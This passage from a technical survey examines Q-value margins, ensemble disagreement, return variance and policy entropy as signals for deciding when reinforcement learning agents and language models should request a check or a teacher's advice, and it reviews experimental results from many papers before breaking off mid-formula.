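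The teacher's rule subtracts the worst action value, rather than the second best, from the best because a beginner might choose any action. If a student has learned to avoid the terrible actions and confuses only the top two, the teacher's margin between those two measures the stakes better.

Importance advising also has practical drawbacks. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that the teacher has to watch every step and may waste advice on states the student has already mastered. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) raises a problem with the Q-values. A teacher's Q-value for an action is accurate only if the student follows the teacher's policy from then on, and a beginner's policy is very different. For example, a teacher that plans far ahead in Pac-Man may recommend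 a move that helps only if a long sequence of good moves follows. A human who gets occasional advice won't complete the sequence, so the move may be a poor one for them.

İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two kinds of signal in a team of agents that learn together. Each agent has a network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to reproduce its output on the states the agent meets. The second network's error stays high in unfamiliar states, and the agent asks its teammates for advice when that error passes a threshold. A teammate first uses its own pair of networks to decide whether it knows the state well enough to answer. In one version, it also applies importance advising, which reserves its limited advice for states where its own Q-values differ widely. *Improving Reinforcement Learning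 with Human Assistance* (2021) gives a fuller list of factors for such a decision: the student's performance and uncertainty, and the quality and cost of the teacher's advice.

### The value of a perfect check between two actions

For two actions, a short formula combines the chance of a mistake with its cost. Let $D$ be the true value of the greedy action minus the true value of the other one. The agent doesn't know $D$. Suppose its belief about $D$ is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on the margin $m$ with standard deviation $s$. A perfect check reveals $D$ before the agent acts. If $D$ is positive, the agent does what it would have done anyway and gains nothing. If $D$ is negative, the agent switches to the other action and gains $-D$. The value of the check is the average gain:

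$$V = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, -D)] = \int_{-\infty}^{0} (-x)\,\frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right)dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$, used below, is the area under it to the left of a point. Substituting $x = m + sz$ gives

$$V = \int_{-\infty}^{-m/s} (-m - sz)\,\varphi(z)\,dz.$$

The $-m$ term contributes $-m$ times the area to the left of $-m/s$, which equals $1 - \Phi(m/s)$. The $-sz$ term contributes $s\,\varphi(m/s)$, because the derivative of $\varphi(z)$ is $-z\varphi(z)$. Together they give

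$$V = s\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) - \frac{m}{s}\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)\right)\right].$$

For example, if a state has a margin of 1 and a spread $s$ of 3, a perfect check is worth about 0.76. If another state has a margin of 0.2 and a spread of 0.1, a perfect check there is worth only about 0.001. A gate that checks whenever the margin is below 0.5 would check the second state and skip the first, which is the wrong choice in both. With a penalty of 0.1 per check, it would lose nearly 0.1 in the second state and miss a net gain of 0.66 in the first.

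With the margin of 1, the agent ranks the actions in the wrong order 37% of the time and loses about 2.1 on average when it does. With the margin of 0.2, it ranks them in the wrong order 2.3% of the time and loses about 0.04.

The ratio $m/s$ determines the chance of a mistake. To get the value of the check, the agent also has to multiply by $s$:

| $m/s$ | Chance that the order is wrong | Value of a perfect check |
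|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 × $s$ |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.20 × $s$ |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 × $s$ |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.0085 × $s$ |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0004 × $s$ |

The top row shows that even an exact tie is not always worth checking. If the estimates are very precise, the two actions really are almost equally good, so the agent can take either.

In this formula, $s$ is the standard deviation of the error in the *difference* between the two Q-values. If the two errors are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, then $s$ is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If the network tends to overrate or underrate both actions together, $s$ is smaller, because the shared part of the error cancels.

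The normal distribution also makes very large errors extremely rare. A network may make them more often in an unfamiliar state, in which case the bottom rows of the table would understate the value of checking.

The formula assumes that the check only reveals which of two known actions is better. A test suite can be worth more because it may show that patch A fails. The agent can then repair the patch, which gives it a new action to choose. So an agent may be certain that A is better than B and still have good reason to run the suite on A.

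### What distorts a margin

Q-learning, a standard way of learning Q-values, tends to produce estimates that are too high. After each action, it moves the estimate toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the highest estimate in the next state. That highest estimate is often one whose error is positive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) gives a simple case in which all $n$ actions have the same true value and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate is then too high by $(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average, or about 0.82 for ten actions. Later updates carry the excess back to earlier states.

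They also prove that this can happen even when the errors are not random or independent. If all $n$ actions in a state have equal true values, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean squared error of $C > 0$, then the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(n-1)}$.

In practice, the amount by which an agent overestimates action values varies between states and actions. This changes the margins, which a uniform overestimate would leave intact. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the value estimates of DQN, a widely used deep Q-learning method, with the rewards its trained agents earned in six Atari games. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the action with the highest estimated value and another to evaluate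 it, so that an error that favors an action in the first network does not also inflate its value. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the true returns.

The margin also has a selection problem, because the agent always subtracts the lower value from the higher. If two actions are truly equal and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the margin averages 1.13 even though the true gap is zero. The formula for $V$ centers the agent's belief on the observed margin, so it undervalues checks in tasks where most true gaps are small. A designer who knows the usual size of the gaps should center the belief closer to zero.

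Margins are measured in units of reward, so a threshold of 0.5 from one task doesn't carry over to a task that scales its rewards differently. Margins also depend on the length of a time step. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, trained an agent to steer a simulated bicycle a hundred times a second, over rides of 50,000 steps or more. A single action barely affects such a ride, so the margins are tiny, even though a run of bad actions makes the bicycle fall over.

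The gap measures the loss from departing from the best action once, and they give an example in which repeating the mistake loses more. An agent can eat cake for an immediate reward, at the risk of ending up permanently in a bad state, or abstain. Abstaining is better by a small amount $\epsilon$, which is the gap. If a faulty estimate makes the agent eat every time it has the choice, it loses $\epsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$, which is almost $2\epsilon$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1.

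Some training methods widen the gaps on purpose, to make the greedy choice less sensitive to errors. Advantage learning, which Baird proposed in 1999 and Bellemare and colleagues adapted, lowers the value of each action that looks worse than the best:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \mathcal{T}Q(s,a) - \alpha\left[\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{T}Q$ is the ordinary update, and $\alpha$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With exact calculations, the final policy is still optimal. In a trial on 60 Atari games, the method scored significantly better than DQN on 37 and worse on one. On a recorded game of Space Invaders, it gave much wider gaps and lower, more realistic values.

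Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, measured the widening in a chain of 11 states where the agent can move left or right. Moving left is always best in the long run, because the largest reward is at the left end. They used a perfect model of the chain, so noise played no part:

| Training rule | Mean gap | Steps to reach the best policy |
|---|---|---|
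| Ordinary update | 1.65 | 78 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 15.71 | 113 |
| Advantage learning | 163.33 | 138 |

All three agents learn to make the same choices in the same task, but their average margins differ by a factor of up to 99. A margin of 10 would be very wide for the first agent and very narrow for the third, so a designer can't compare margins between agents that learned by different rules.

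Ordinary advantage learning multiplies every gap by $1/(1-\alpha)$ in the long run, so it doesn't change how states rank by gap. A gate that checks the 5% of states with the narrowest gaps would still pick the same ones. The clipped version applies the extra subtraction only to actions whose values are already close to the best, so it can change which states have the narrowest gaps.

Widening the gap also does harm while the agent still ranks the actions wrongly. After ten steps in the chain, the agent preferred to move right in seven of the 11 states because the rewards there came sooner. Advantage learning then lowers the value of the correct action and widens the gap in favor of the wrong one. An agent partway through training can therefore have a wide margin even though its policy is bad.

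### Estimating the error alongside the margin

Crockett and colleagues compared the margin directly with other signals. They trained 200 policies for a robot that had to reach a tennis ball in a small maze while avoiding a trap. They stopped training early, so that on average 91.8% of the chosen actions were right. An action counted as right if following the policy from there reached the ball within 30 moves. For each signal, they flagged the 15% of states in which it indicated the least confidence.

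The margin flagged 67.3% of the wrong actions, while flagging states at random would have caught about 15%. We calculate from these averages that roughly 37% of the flagged states had a wrong action. Many of the false alarms came from states with two equally good routes, where the margin is small but either choice is fine.

A signal based on the recent history of each Q-value did better, flagging 82.7% of the wrong actions. For each state, the researchers kept the last 20 estimates from training, averaged random groups of three, and took the 90th percentile of those averages. The signal is the distance between that percentile and the current estimate. It is large if the estimate was still changing when training stopped, so it measures error in the estimate rather than how close the action values are to each other. The researchers then tested the signal with seven people, who each supervised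 the robot while playing a memory game. The robot reached an average of 24.0 balls in two minutes when it asked for help, compared with 19.3 when the person decided when to take over.

They also tried adding error information to the margin itself, but this did much worse, flagging only 28.9% of the wrong actions. The method replaced each Q-value with an optimistic figure, the 90th percentile of a bell curve fitted to its history, and took the margin between the two highest figures. It may have failed because uncertainty about the leading action can widen this margin and so be counted as confidence. Suppose one action has an estimate of 1 with a spread of 3, and another has an estimate of 0 with a spread of 0.1. The optimistic figures are about 4.8 and 0.1, so the margin grows from 1 to 4.7. The formula for $V$ keeps the spread separate from the margin, and a larger spread makes a check more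 valuable.

**Disagreement between heads.** Da Silva and colleagues estimate error from disagreement within a single network. Their method, Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice (RCMP), gives the network several output layers, or *heads*, each of which makes its own estimate of every Q-value. The heads start from different random weights and can train on different samples, so they disagree at first and converge as they learn. The signal is the variance between the $h$ heads, averaged over the actions:

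$$\mu(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \operatorname{Var}\big(Q_1(s,a), \ldots, Q_h(s,a)\big).$$

The agent has five heads and asks a demonstrator what to do when $\mu(s)$ exceeds a fixed threshold of about 0.1. The student in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a threshold that adapts during training.

They compared RCMP with importance advising, advice at random moments and no advice. In a grid with holes to avoid, they gave each learner up to 700 steps of advice from an optimal demonstrator and repeated the experiment 200 times. RCMP tied with importance advising for the best performance and used less advice than either of the other advised learners, because it stopped requesting advice once the heads' estimates agreed. In Pong, it clearly beat all the alternatives, again with less advice, but this is weaker evidence because it rests on 20 runs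 and 60% confidence intervals.

These experiments measure how fast an agent learns with advice, not how well it catches mistakes after training. The averaged variance is flawed for catching mistakes because the heads can disagree about each action's value while agreeing on the gap between actions. Suppose five heads value patch A at −6, −8, −10, −12 and −14, and each values patch B exactly 20 lower. The variance is 8 for each patch, yet all five heads prefer A by 20. To estimate $s$, a designer should compute the difference between A and B in each head and take the standard deviation of those differences, which is zero here. The Pong experiment used A3C, which estimates how good a state is overall but not the value of each action, so a designer cannot use its heads to check whether the agent has ranked its actions correctly.

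**Variance of the return.** Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use the spread of possible outcomes instead. Their agent, HULA, learns Q-values as usual and also $M(s,a)$, the expected *square* of the return (the total future reward). The variance is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = M(s,a) - Q(s,a)^2.$$

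The agent learns $M$ in much the same way as $Q$. If it receives reward $r$ now and return $R'$ from the next state onward, the squared return is $(r + \gamma R')^2$. Each update therefore moves $M$ toward

$$r^2 + 2\gamma r\,Q(s',a') + \gamma^2 M(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. (The paper's printed version leaves out the $r$ in the middle term.) After training, the agent calls an expert whenever the variance reaches a threshold.

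HULA needs no expert during training. Singi and colleagues compared it with an agent that learned to call the expert as one of its actions, at a penalty for each call. In the simpler mazes, training each such agent took about 70,000 expert calls. The results differed by maze:

- In a maze with traps, the two agents performed about equally well for the same number of calls.
- In a maze with a risky shortcut, the agent that trained with the expert did better. It learned to head for the shortcut because it could call for help there, while HULA had learned to avoid the area.
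- In a maze where the agent saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it, HULA did better when it could make more than two and up to eight calls. With more calls, they were equal.

The variance of the return includes chance in the environment, which the heads in RCMP would gradually learn to ignore. In the first two mazes the floor was slippery, so the agent's chosen move worked only 45% of the time, and otherwise the agent moved in a random direction. The agent already knew a good policy, and the variance near a trap came mostly from the risk of slipping. Calling the expert helped because the expert's moves never slipped. An expert who gave better advice but slipped just as often could have helped little there. The third maze is a more realistic test for most checks because the expert could see the whole map and so had information that the agent lacked.

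An agent also can't tell from high variance whether another action would be better. If two actions each have an even chance of returning 0 or 100, both have a variance of 2,500 and a Q-value of 50, so checking which Q-value is higher can't improve the agent's choice.

### Safety margins in BeamRider

A designer can also leave the gap as it is and use simulations to learn what each size of gap means. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* for BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player's ship shoots at enemy ships. They define the *true criticality* of a moment as the average reward the agent would lose if it took $n$ random actions in a row and then returned to its policy. They measured it by replaying the game many times from that moment, which is too slow to do during play. Their faster substitute is the gap between the best and worst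 actions. For an agent trained with APE-X, this is the difference between the two actions' Q-values. An A3C agent has no Q-values, so they use the difference between the log probabilities of its most and least likely actions.

They then ran 1,000 episodes for comparison and built a table that converts the gap into a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent can take before there is a 5% chance of losing more than a chosen amount of reward. The safety margin is measured in actions rather than Q-value units, so a supervisor can understand "two mistakes from a serious loss" without knowing the scale of the Q-values.

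If the method works, safety margins should fall shortly before the agent loses its ship. These are the averages for two levels of tolerable loss:

| Agent and tolerable loss | 4 steps before death | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Average over all play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X, 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| APE-X, 1.0 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| A3C, 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
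| A3C, 1.0 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

The A3C agent's safety margin was already well below average four steps before death. The APE-X agent's margin was still about average then and fell only in the last two steps, which leaves a human supervisor very little time to react.

Just before death, the gap was in the top 5% of all values in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X. A signal unrelated to danger would be in its top 5% in about 5% of cases. A longer work, *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024), suggests that supervising 5% of the A3C agent's decisions could therefore prevent almost half of its losses. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the supervisor always knows a better move and that one move is enough to save the ship. Even then, this gate would miss 53% of the A3C agent's deaths and 78% of the APE-X agent's.

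The longer work also criticizes the usual way of testing these signals, which is to force bad actions at the moments with the highest scores and see how far the total reward falls. This test exposes false alarms but can miss dangerous moments with low scores. Measuring true criticality across the whole range of scores reveals both.

Random actions show how bad a mistake would be, so a safety margin based on them is closer to importance advising than to a measure of confidence. A well-trained agent may handle a critical moment perfectly, in which case a check would cost money without changing anything. The signal based on action probabilities also gave more warning than the one based on Q-values, but the two agents were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the signal.

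## Using policy entropy as a confidence signal

Many agents don't compute Q-values, so they have no Q-value margin. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, trains one network to output action probabilities and another to estimate how good each state is overall. Language models also output probabilities. Policy entropy is the easiest confidence signal to obtain for these agents because they already compute the probabilities to act.

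### Normalized entropy and its link to the margin

The maximum entropy grows with the number of actions, so designers often divide by it:

$$\hat{H}(s) = \frac{H(s)}{\ln |A|},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. This *normalized entropy* runs from 0 to 1. For the three patches it is 0.61/1.10, or 0.56. Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, use it in a training method called SAGE. A learner asks a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, for advice when the normalized entropy passes a threshold.

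Even on this common scale, a threshold means different things in different tasks. An agent that splits its probability evenly between two actions scores 1 if those are its only actions, but only 0.30 if it has ten. In EZPoints, one of the SAGE tasks, the agent builds a formula from the numbers on two cards. It has 13 actions, of which at most five are legal at any moment. A learner that knew only which actions were illegal, and chose evenly among the other five, would score ln 5/ln 13, or 0.63. The threshold for this task was 0.75, so that learner would not ask for help, even though it had not learned how to build the formula.

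Entropy and the Q-value margin are closely related if the agent turns Q-values into probabilities with a *softmax*:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}.$$

The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how strongly the policy favors higher values. Dividing the probability of the best action by that of the second best gives $e^{m/\tau}$, where $m$ is the margin. With only two actions, the best one therefore has probability

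$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/\tau}}.$$

The entropy is $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $p$ is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is negative when $p$ is above one half. A wider margin raises $p$ and so lowers the entropy. The entropy is 0.69 when the margin is zero, 0.58 when the margin equals the temperature, and 0.37 when the margin is twice the temperature. If the temperature is the same in every state, both signals rank the states in the same order of confidence, so any threshold on entropy has an equivalent threshold on the margin.

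With more than two actions, the orders can differ. Let $\Delta_a$ be the amount by which the Q-value of action $a$ falls short of the best. Putting the softmax into the definition of entropy gives

$$H(s) = \ln \sum_b e^{-\Delta_b/\tau} + \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\Delta_a.$$

The shortfall of every action affects the entropy, whereas the margin is only the smallest shortfall among the alternatives. Here are two policies over five actions:

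| Action probabilities | Entropy | Normalized entropy | Probability gap | Q-value margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 1.79 × $\tau$ |

(Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, but very low Q-values bring them as close as we like.) An agent using the margin would check the top state first, while one using entropy would check the bottom state first. With a threshold of 0.75 on normalized entropy, the agent would check only the bottom state.

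Which state the agent should check first depends on how it picks its action. An agent that samples from its policy would take one of the four less favored actions 40% of the time in the bottom state, and a check could prevent that. In the top state, the two likely actions have equal estimated values, so sampling does no harm by the agent's estimates. An agent that always takes its most probable action never takes the other four. If its probabilities also accurately estimate how likely each action is to be right, this agent is wrong 50% of the time in the top state and 40% in the bottom one. It should check the top state first, unless errors in the bottom state do more harm.

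Entropy is no longer tied to the margin if the probabilities don't come from Q-values. A PPO network applies the softmax to its raw outputs, called *logits*, which are not estimates of reward. The probabilities of the three patches don't follow from their Q-values either, because no single temperature fits them all. Patches A and B imply a temperature of about 12, and patches B and C imply about 46. In an agent like this, entropy and the margin can disagree even when there are only two actions.

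### Equally good actions and confident mistakes

High entropy may mean only that the agent has several good options. If a robot can go around a table on either side, a policy that picks each side half the time is behaving well, and checking its choice would not improve it. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to distrust entropy in reinforcement learning, where a state often has no single correct action. The Q-value margin has the same weakness, since it is zero when the two best actions have equal values.

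When a robot chooses continuous movements, the entropy of its policy depends on the units of measurement. This *differential entropy* replaces the sum over actions with an integral and has no fixed limits. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of one centimeter, it is about −3.2 if the designer measures movement in meters and 3.7 in millimeters. In the continuous control tasks that Bykovets and colleagues studied, the policy is a bell curve with the same width in every state. Its entropy is therefore the same in every state, so a gate cannot use it to decide which states to check.

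Hagenow and Shah (2025), in *REALM*, deal with both problems by estimating how much uncertainty would remain after each kind of human help. Their robot samples many possible movements from its policy and sorts them into clusters. If the movements form two tight clusters, such as left and right around an obstacle, the entropy within each cluster is low, so a person can resolve most of the uncertainty by picking one. Picking one helps little when there are no clear clusters, and the person may need to steer the robot instead. The robot weighs the remaining entropy against the effort each kind of help requires. Hagenow and Shah scale entropy between a lower limit based on the imprecision of a human operator and an upper limit based on the range of movements in the training data.

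The method assumes that variation in the policy usually means the robot needs help. Hagenow and Shah acknowledge that this assumption fails when the robot has learned several valid routes from demonstrations. The robot would then ask an unnecessary question, though one that takes little effort to answer.

Low entropy can be more dangerous than high entropy, because the agent then acts without a check. A policy network outputs probabilities in every state, and they may not be spread out even when the state is unlike any in its training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network can be overconfident in such states. Training pushes the logits far apart on familiar inputs. The network's outputs change gradually as the input changes, so nearby inputs also get one probability close to 1, but the right answer can change abruptly. For example, a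 coding agent might write a patch in an obscure language as confidently as in a common one that looks similar, even though the same command does something different in the obscure language.

Bad advice can also produce false confidence. Bonetta and colleagues point out that a learner that copies a teacher's plausible mistake becomes more certain of it. Its policy entropy falls, so it is less likely to ask for advice again in similar states.

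### How training changes entropy

Designers often add an *entropy bonus* to the reward during training so that the agent keeps trying different actions. We can see its effect in a task with a single step. Suppose the agent maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) + \alpha H(\pi).$$

With an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$, the best policy is a softmax of the Q-values with temperature $\alpha$. For two actions with a Q-value margin of 2, the entropy is 0.37 if $\alpha$ is 1 and 0.67 if $\alpha$ is 5. The higher entropy doesn't mean the agent has less information about the actions. Entropies are therefore not comparable between agents with different bonuses, even on the same task.

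Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually lowers entropy. Here, a language model answers math or programming problems, and a program marks each final answer right or wrong. In GRPO, a common method, the model samples a group of answers to each question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The entropy often falls very low, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. *STARE* (2026) describes it as a common problem of methods like GRPO and notes that sampling at a higher temperature only delays it.

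Ma and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The model's average confidence, computed from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, while the variance of the confidence scores fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Overconfidence, measured as the average amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. A gate that checked every answer with confidence below 0.90 would have checked a large share of answers before the training and probably very few afterwards.

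They also show that, without an entropy bonus, a model loses no reward by putting all its probability on one correct answer path. They claim to prove that every optimal policy does this, but a policy that spreads its probability over several correct paths earns the same full reward, so it is optimal too.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO to examine how entropy collapse affects the difference between right and wrong answers. They compared the average log probability per token in each. Before training, right answers generally had higher probabilities than wrong ones. Training raised both and narrowed the difference. This is worse for a gate than a uniform rise in confidence, which a designer could correct by moving the threshold.

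An entropy bonus reduced both overconfidence and entropy collapse. Jin and colleagues tried coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and both problems were mildest with the largest coefficient and most severe with the negative one.

Less obvious training settings also affect entropy. GRPO limits, or *clips*, how far one update can change a token's probability, by default to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28, entropy rose instead of collapsing, because unlikely tokens in good answers could gain more probability. Reducing the lower limit to 0.72 made the collapse worse, because unlikely tokens in bad answers could lose more. Training on less varied problems also lowered entropy.

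A fall in entropy is not a reliable sign of improvement either. A model trained with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting level kept its entropy and reached higher accuracy on AIME 2024 than the model whose entropy collapsed. Across seven benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 for programming to 0.63 for following instructions. Average entropy doesn't show whether the model has dropped wrong answers, redundant phrasing or correct alternatives, which are the three possible reasons for a fall given in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026).

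### Policy entropy in unfamiliar states

Two experiments with PPO tested whether entropy rises in states the agent has not encountered before. Both measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen familiar one. A signal unrelated to familiarity scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained 40 agents on four levels each of CoinRun, a game in which a program generates new levels. They kept the eight agents that reached the maximum score and compared each one's policy entropy in states from its training levels with its entropy in states from newly generated levels.

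After full training, policy entropy had a median AUC of 0.63, ranging from 0.52 to 0.76 across agents. Three detectors that used only the game images had medians of 0.65 to 0.69. The entropy of the same policies after their first training update had a higher median than all of these, at 0.74.

Surprisingly, a policy with almost no skill recognizes unfamiliar states better than a finished one. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later specializes in features that help it win, which may not help it recognize new levels. A designer could save the early policy and run it alongside the finished one as a detector, but its entropy would then measure how unusual the image is and have little connection to what the finished agent has learned about its actions.

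Bykovets and colleagues ran a harder test on four Atari games. They took the unfamiliar states from recordings of human players who had reached later stages of the games than the agents had. Besides entropy, they tested disagreement within a single network using *Masksembles*, which applies a fixed set of masks that each switch off different parts of the network, creating several overlapping subnetworks. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the subnetworks' logits, averaged over the actions.

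| Game | AUC of entropy | AUC of disagreement | Game score, ordinary PPO | Game score, Masksembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 0.53 | 0.79 | 3,899 | 3,524 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.51 | 0.86 | 2,405 | 1,856 |
| Berzerk | 0.48 | 0.77 | 584 | 648 |
| Space Invaders | 0.45 | 0.58 | 866 | 587 |

Entropy was close to useless, even though the table shows its best result across the network designs tested. Disagreement worked much better in three games, but the masks lowered the agent's score in three of the four. An ensemble of four separate networks scored only 123 points in Seaquest, and its disagreement over actions was also a poor signal, with an AUC between 0.40 and 0.51. Bykovets and colleagues suspect that PPO performs worse when several different networks learn from shared experience.

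In an earlier experiment, disagreement between Q-value estimates had distinguished a familiar task from an unfamiliar one. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained agents to cross a small grid from left to right, then made them cross from right to left. In a network with ten heads, the heads' estimates differed more on the reversed task throughout training. Dropout, which creates variation by randomly switching off parts of the network, did not reliably separate the two tasks.

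None of these experiments measured whether the agent chose the wrong action. An agent may handle a new CoinRun level well, and high entropy there would then trigger an unnecessary check. It may also make mistakes on levels it has practiced. The results give good reason to doubt entropy as a signal of distribution shift, but they don't establish how well it predicts errors in familiar states.

### Asking a teacher during training

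SAGE tests entropy as a gate more directly. The learner is a small PPO agent, and its teacher is a much larger vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B in most tasks. When the learner's normalized policy entropy rises above a threshold, the teacher picks the action and the learner carries it out. The learner also trains to copy the teacher's choices, giving more weight to those that seem to lead to higher rewards. It never calls the teacher after training.

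Bonetta and colleagues tested the trained agents on new versions of six tasks. The table gives the average of the best returns from three training runs.

| Task | PPO without a teacher | Teacher acting alone | Learner trained with SAGE | Training steps with a teacher call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardMaze (match the suit of a card) | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 13.3% |
| FrozenLake (cross ice with holes) | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.103 | 1.7% |
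| EZPoints (make 12 from two cards) | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 1.2% |
| Fetch (pick up a named object) | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 | 2.7% |
| GoToDoor (reach a named door) | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 1.5% |
| LavaGap (cross a gap in lava) | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 | 2.0% |

CardMaze rewards the agent only after five correct choices in a row. The teacher could not do this reliably, but it was right often enough for the learner to find the reward and then outperform the teacher. In LavaGap, PPO already did well on its own, and the teacher's advice made the learner worse. In a preliminary test in ALFWorld, a simulated household, the learner called a different teacher on 26.9% of steps and raised its return from 0.111 to 0.150.

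The same entropy signal led to very different results with different teachers. With Gemma3-27B as the teacher, the learner got a perfect return of 10 in EZPoints, although Gemma acting alone averaged −3.4. In LavaGap, Gemma's advice reduced the learner's return to zero. Entropy measures only how undecided the learner is, so it can't show whether the teacher would do better. Jitkrittum and colleagues found the same limitation in gates that use only the first model's confidence.

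The results do not show how much it helps to use entropy to decide when to call the teacher. Bonetta and colleagues compare SAGE with methods that call the teacher at every step and with PPO alone, but not with a learner that makes the same number of calls at random moments. When they removed the copying and left the entropy gate in place, returns collapsed in every task, even with a rule-based expert as the teacher. The percentages also count only new calls, and the learner reuses the teacher's stored answers in identical states, so it may follow advice on more steps than the percentages show.

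The thresholds also varied between tasks. On CardMaze, values from about 0.05 to 0.45 worked well, and Bonetta and colleagues used 0.25. They used 0.75 on the other five tasks. If there are four actions and the three less likely ones are equally probable, an agent with a threshold of 0.25 asks whenever its most likely action has a probability below about 0.93. With a threshold of 0.75, it asks only when that probability is below about 0.65.

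### Tokens, answers and decisions in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its policy entropy could mean the entropy of at least three distributions: one over the next token, one over whole answers, or one over a short list of decisions.

**Next-token entropy** is available at every step with almost no extra computation, and researchers often average it over the output. It includes uncertainty about wording, so it can be high when a model might begin its answer with either "The" or "In", even if it would identify the same file as the source of a bug either way. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) also describes how the entropy per token grows as a generated text gets longer. During training, the model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, where errors accumulate. A long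 patch may therefore have a higher average entropy than a short one for reasons unrelated to whether it works.

**Answer entropy** ignores the wording. The system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

$$H_{\text{answer}} = -\sum_{c} P(c) \ln P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of probability in group $c$. Suppose a model names the faulty file in ten different sentences, and nine of them name the same file. If we treat every sentence as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. After grouping, it is 0.33. Researchers call this *semantic entropy*. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, cite earlier work in which it detected false statements better than signals from a single answer. The extra samples are an expense that the agent pays before it decides whether to run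 the check. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also has an answer entropy of zero.

**Decision entropy** applies when the model has to choose from a fixed list, such as merge, test or discard. The system takes the probabilities of the allowed choices, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes their entropy. This usually takes only one pass through the model. If the model reasons in writing before it decides, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write. Suppose half of its possible lines of reasoning lead firmly to merging and the other half firmly to discarding. The decision entropy is then near zero after any one line of reasoning, even though the entropy of the decisions across many samples is 0.69.

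### An entropy gate for a verifier

LipoAgent uses decision entropy to decide when one language model should check another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LipoAgent*, built it to screen lipids, the fatty molecules that carry messenger RNA into cells. A predictor model judges whether a lipid is toxic and, if it isn't, rates how well it delivers its cargo on a scale from 1 to 10. The confidence is one minus the normalized entropy of the ten ratings:

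$$\text{Conf}(x) = 1 - \frac{H(p_{\text{eff}})}{\ln 10},$$

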